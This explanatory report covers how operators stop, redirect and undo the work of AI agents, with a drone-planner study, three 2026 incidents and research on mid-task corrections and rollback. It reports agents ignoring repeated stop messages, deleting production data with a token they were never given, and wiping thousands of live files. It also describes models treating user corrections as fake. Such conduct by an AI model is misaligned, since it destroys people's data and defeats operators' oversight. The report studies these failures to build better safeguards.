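Such a planner scores each possible plan by multiplying how well the plan meets each aim by that aim's weight and adding the results. In an invented example, plan A scores 0.8 for searching new ground and 0.2 for tracking targets already found, while plan B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If searching has a weight of 1 and tracking 0.05, plan A wins by 0.81 to 0.445. If the operator swaps the weights, plan B wins by 0.92 to 0.24.

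Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this with 30 people in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. Each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Ten people had a planner with fixed priorities. Another ten could select one of five priorities at a time, such as covering ground or saving fuel, and the last ten could select any combination. Everyone ran two 20-minute missions, and in one of them the orders changed every five minutes.

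The three groups performed about equally well overall, but people who could combine priorities answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups. They also updated a target's status better than the group with fixed priorities when new intelligence arrived. Choosing priorities may have kept them thinking about the mission's purpose, even though they never steered a vehicle.

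People who could select only one priority found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put searching first. After that, they had to keep switching priorities to balance several aims. They switched about 28 times in 20 minutes, compared with 12 times for people who could combine priorities. Three of them, and nobody in the other groups, destroyed a target when their orders forbade it. Clare and colleagues think the constant adjusting probably made such errors more likely. But that difference could easily be luck, because three rule-breakers assigned to groups at random would all land in the same one about 9 percent of the time.

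Letting operators change the planner's weights may also have a benefit that equal performance scores don't show. In an earlier experiment that Clare and colleagues describe, six people planned drone missions, and their plans scored best when they couldn't change the weights. But the scores counted only target value and time, while the participants had also been trying to avoid risk. A planner with fixed weights will usually score best on the measure its designers chose, even if the operator cares about something else.

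The task list had nowhere to record a scratched camera, and adjustable priorities have a similar limit because they help only with what the designers included. Even in the group with the most control, one participant felt they "had to trick it into doing things."

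## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Three accidents in 2026 show where efforts to stop a harmful agent or undo its damage can fail. Most of the details come from the people involved, and nobody has independently confirmed all of them.

### An inbox in February

Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, used an agent called OpenClaw that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat. She asked it to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox.

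Her real inbox was far bigger. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when the record of an agent's work gets too long, the program replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. According to Yue, whose explanation Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction.

Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. A note in one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

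The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Neither that summary nor Yue's post mentions whether she recovered them. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she probably could have recovered them if the agent only moved them to the trash.

Yue noticed the error, understood it and gave the right command within about a minute, but the command had no effect. The messages may have been queued behind the agent's current work, or the agent may have read them and carried on.

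### Nine seconds in April

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder describes how the company lost data on Friday, April 24, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). That afternoon, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The agent ran into mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with one request. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and the backups stored with it.

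| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday, within 10 minutes | Crane alerted Railway's chief executive publicly on X |
| Saturday | Renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and helped rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data |
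| Sunday evening | Railway's chief executive stepped in, according to Upsun, a competing host |
| Monday, April 27 | Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data |

*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up any backups.

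Nobody could have stopped this deletion by watching the agent, because it took only a single request and there was nothing left to interrupt once Railway accepted it. The data was still recoverable for at least two more days, but Crane didn't know that, and Railway couldn't confirm it for more than a day. As a result, a small company and its customers spent a weekend rebuilding records that still existed.

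When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That is plausible, but an agent's later account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action.

### 103 seconds in September

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a third case from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. A developer asked Claude Code to update a duplicate of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script couldn't update the duplicate in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

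The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and emptied it. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. The old copy accounted for 7,332 of the deleted files, and the developer counted the other 48,218 as live files. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished by then.

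This correction failed because the developer didn't notice the problem in time. The script deleted about 540 files a second, so even a developer who saw the problem immediately and took 10 seconds to stop it would have lost around 5,400 files. No recovery has been reported. The script damaged the folder that held the project's Git history, the record of earlier versions that programmers normally use to undo mistakes, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes that history as unrecoverable. The developer had no current copy on a remote server. PocketOS's ordinary backups were similarly vulnerable because they were on the disk that the agent deleted.

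### What a working stop needs

A stop command shouldn't depend on the model reading a chat message and acting on it. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged this, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug. A more dependable stop command goes to the program that carries out the model's commands, which can block any further ones, whatever the model writes next. Yue would have needed a button on her phone that connected to this program rather than to the conversation. An operator can sometimes also cut off the agent's access to the services it is using, for instance by revoking its access to an email account from any browser.

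The operator also has to stop everything the agent has started. In September, a script was deleting the files, and a script can keep running after the agent that launched it has stopped. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site, describes a deletion that Claude Code had started in the background. The agent eventually noticed and issued commands to kill it, but the deletion ran for four minutes. If an agent and all its scripts run inside one container, a sealed-off part of the computer, the operator can shut everything down together.

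A container on the operator's laptop can't stop a request that another company's server has already accepted, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's volume. The operator would have to cancel it there, if the service allows it. If a coordinating agent has given work to five others and the operator stops one of them, the coordinator may treat this as a crash and give the same job to another. The operator therefore has to stop the coordinator first, or all six at once.

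### When stopping halfway is worse

Finally, the machine needs a safe state to stop in. Suppose an agent is moving $500 between two accounts and has taken the money out of the first but not yet paid it into the second. Stopping then would leave the money in neither account. Even if the transfer was a mistake, it would be better to let the agent finish and then move the money back. Standing still wasn't a safe state for the Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout either.

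Whether to stop immediately depends on the cost of continuing to the next safe point. If the agent does *h* dollars of harm per second, the next safe point is *t* seconds away and a half-finished job would cost *m* dollars to sort out, the operator should stop at once when

h × t > m

In an invented example, an agent is reorganizing an online shop's database at a busy time. The shop loses $1 a second in missed orders while the agent works, and the job needs another 20 seconds, so finishing it would lose $20. Stopping now would leave the database unusable for an hour and lose $3,600, so the operator should let the agent finish. Stopping was the better choice for the September script, because it was destroying hundreds of live files every second and a half-deleted mirror would have done little harm.

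Operators can rarely do this calculation during an emergency, so designers should make safe points frequent. Databases can help by grouping changes into transactions, which are applied either completely or not at all. If both halves of a transfer are in one transaction, stopping in the middle leaves the $500 in the first account. This works only for changes inside the database. If the agent has also emailed the customer, canceling the transaction won't unsend the email.

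### The European rule on stopping

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state." They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act requires these measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

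These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The rule probably wouldn't have covered any of the three accidents, since sorting email and writing ordinary software aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It would cover an agent that rejects job applicants. The article doesn't specify how quickly the system must halt or whether programs it has started must halt too. A chat message that the agent can ignore would be hard to defend as a stop button, but regulators haven't yet had to decide such a case.

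### New instructions in the middle of a task

Operators often want to redirect an agent rather than stop it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models and 165 tasks on copies of real websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They gave each agent a request that was incomplete, mistaken or too detailed. After the agent had taken about 60 percent of the steps it would have taken on the original request, they sent a message correcting the request.

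The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often three models completed the task the user finally wanted.

| Model | Missing detail, no update | Missing detail, update | Mistaken request, no update | Mistaken request, update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 4% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 2% | 54% |

Late corrections helped a lot, but even the best of these models still failed almost half the time. Some of those failures would have happened without the delay, but these figures don't show how many, because the comparison is with agents that never received the correction, not with agents that had the right request from the start.

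An agent can accept a correction without carrying it out. In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a museum. The agent could acknowledge this but leave the old starting point in the map's form, and so report times for the wrong trip. An operator who saw only the acknowledgment would think the correction had worked.

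These results look more hopeful than those of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, in which clarifications after the midpoint made agents do worse than no clarification. The tasks may explain the difference. Changing the starting point on a map takes a few clicks, and the agents could take up to 30 more actions after the update. An agent that has built half a spreadsheet from the wrong file has much more to undo.

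Zou and colleagues also delivered the missing information in one, two or three separate messages. Most models did better with each additional message, but DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 21.2 to 20.6 percent after the third. The researchers interpret this as later updates interfering with earlier ones, though the drop is one task out of 165.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, measured more directly how the timing of a correction affects accuracy. They changed a detail in math and programming problems, let a model start reasoning, and inserted a correction between 10 and 90 percent of the way through. Accuracy generally fell as the correction came later, by up to 60 percent.

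They attribute roughly 80 percent of these errors to what they call self-doubt, in which the model treated the correction as possibly fake and continued with the original problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice confirming that the update came from the user fixed this on two easier sets of math questions, but not on competition math or programming. Most of the models tested were small ones that anyone can download, and current leading models may do better.

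Some doubt about updates is also useful, since an attacker could put a fake message on a web page and easily hijack an agent that believed every update. The program that runs the agent should therefore mark the operator's messages in a way a web page can't imitate.

Wu and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and made the models answer immediately. On hard problems, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, they reasoned in the code comments. This is another reason to build a stop into the program around the model. Neither experiment tested whether an agent obeys an order to stop acting or cleans up what it did under the old instruction.

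### Ways to lengthen the correction window

When a correction takes longer than the correction window, the operator can try to work faster or make the window longer. Nobody can react reliably to a nine-second deletion, so making the window longer is more promising for fast agents. Abdelwahab describes Railway's version of this approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast."

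| Method | What it gives the operator | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Working on a copy | A result to inspect before it replaces the original | Emails or payments sent from the copy; a leak of the data in it |
| Staged release | Time to find errors while they affect few people | Messages or charges the first group has already received |
| Delayed deletion | A fixed period in which to cancel | Overwritten data; sent messages, payments and leaks |
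| Snapshot | A return to an earlier state | Anything that has left the saved system |
| Compensating action | A way to offset an effect in someone else's system | A disclosure; the time a message spent unrefuted |
| Narrow permissions | Fewer actions that need undoing | Any action the agent was allowed to take |

Working on a copy protects the original only if nothing in the copy gives the agent access to the original. The September agent was deleting a copy when it followed the junctions out of it, and the PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found a token that also worked on the live environment.

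Staging can mean holding changes for review. Railway's dashboard collects changes, shows the operator what will be different and applies them only after the operator confirms. Staging can also mean releasing a change to a few people first. If a faulty price rule overcharges each customer by $5, trying it on 1 percent of 100,000 customers limits the refunds to $5,000 instead of $500,000. But a one-day trial won't reveal an error that appears only on the monthly bill.

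### Delayed deletion and snapshots

With delayed deletion, a service hides data at once but destroys it later. Before the PocketOS accident, Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so the delay would have let him restore the data and spared him the weekend's disruption. But 48 hours would be too short for a company that lost its data on a Friday afternoon and didn't notice until Monday.

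The length of the delay can determine whether an agent's action can be undone. Docker, which sells software for isolating agents, describes how a man named Davidov let an agent delete temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, using commands that bypassed the Mac's Trash. He recovered them only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

Without such a copy, deleted files often can't be recovered. Solid-state drives, which most new computers use, clear the space that deleted files occupied. In the four-minute deletion, recovery software could still list the files' names but found only zeros where their contents had been.

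Delayed deletion also protects only what the service treats as deleted. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally wiped the contents of a live database asked for the same kind of recovery PocketOS had received. A reply called the two cases very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume. The customer had lost data inside a volume that still existed.

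A snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, can bring back overwritten data as well, but restoring it erases the good work done since. With daily snapshots, the average loss is half a day of work. PocketOS was missing three months of data until Railway found the newer data. Snapshots also cover only part of what an agent can change. In the coding service Replit, returning to a checkpoint restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the live database, which has its own recovery system (Replit's *Data recovery* describes both).

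If an operator restores the files but not the agent's memory, the agent may remember finishing a step and not notice that the work is no longer in the files. But if the agent forgets everything, it may repeat its mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the files and the agent's memory together, but gives the agent notes about the failed attempt.

The riskiest gap is that restoring a snapshot doesn't undo actions outside it. Suppose an agent pays a $900 invoice, fails at the next step and goes back to a snapshot from before the payment. Nothing in its memory or files now shows that it has paid, so it pays again. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) mentions ACRFence, a system that deals with this by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects and checking it before the agent retries anything.

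### Compensating actions

When nobody can restore an outside system, an agent may be able to take a second action that offsets the first. In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out a method for this called the saga pattern, which pairs each step in a long job with an action that compensates for it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't get a car, it cancels the two bookings in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to groups of language-model agents and saves the inputs and results of every step, so that the system can compensate for any step much later.

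Compensation rarely restores exactly what was there before. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a reversible action as one with an inverse that leaves the world as if neither had happened. Renaming a file is reversible in this sense, but booking a flight isn't if canceling it costs $75. A refund may need the cooperation of whoever received the money, and correcting an email doesn't change the fact that 5,000 people have read the original. Disclosure is the hardest case. If an agent posts a password, the operator can change it so that the posted one no longer works, but a patient's diagnosis can't be replaced that way.

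Other agents can also make it harder to undo a change. Suppose one agent raises a price from $20 to $25, and another then takes 10 percent off, making it $22.50. Undoing the first change by setting the price back to $20 would also erase the discount. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that rolling back one agent may require coordination with the rest.

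Few systems can undo much of what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found that reversing the consequences of a bad record was the rarest capability it examined. Undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. One reason is that a system has to log what each record leads to as it happens, and most don't.

### Permissions and irreversible actions

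Of these methods, only narrow permissions work before the error. Crane had created the PocketOS token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete databases. Railway replied that it offers narrower tokens, but its setup process didn't make clear which to choose. Both complaints seem fair. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists limit an agent to one project or environment. Crane also wanted limits on the type of action, so that a token for web addresses couldn't delete anything even in the right project.

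An agent also has the permissions of every password and token it can find, whether or not the operator meant to grant them. For example, nobody gave the PocketOS agent that token for its task.

The Five-Plane architecture sorts actions by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. An action's name isn't always enough to classify it. Until April, deleting a Railway volume was reversible from the dashboard but irreversible through the programming interface. Labels from the tool's maker aren't always reliable either. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets the maker label a tool as read-only or destructive, but warns users not to trust the label unless they trust its source.

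A program can also estimate whether an action is reversible. *POLAR* (2026) describes one that looks for a sequence of actions that would undo each proposed call, and blocks the call if its reversibility score is too low. The tested version checks the call against the current state but doesn't simulate all of the call's effects. A script that deletes "the old mirror" could pass such a check unless the check also followed the 614 junctions. If neither the operator nor the program can establish that an action is reversible, the agent should treat it as permanent and ask before taking it.
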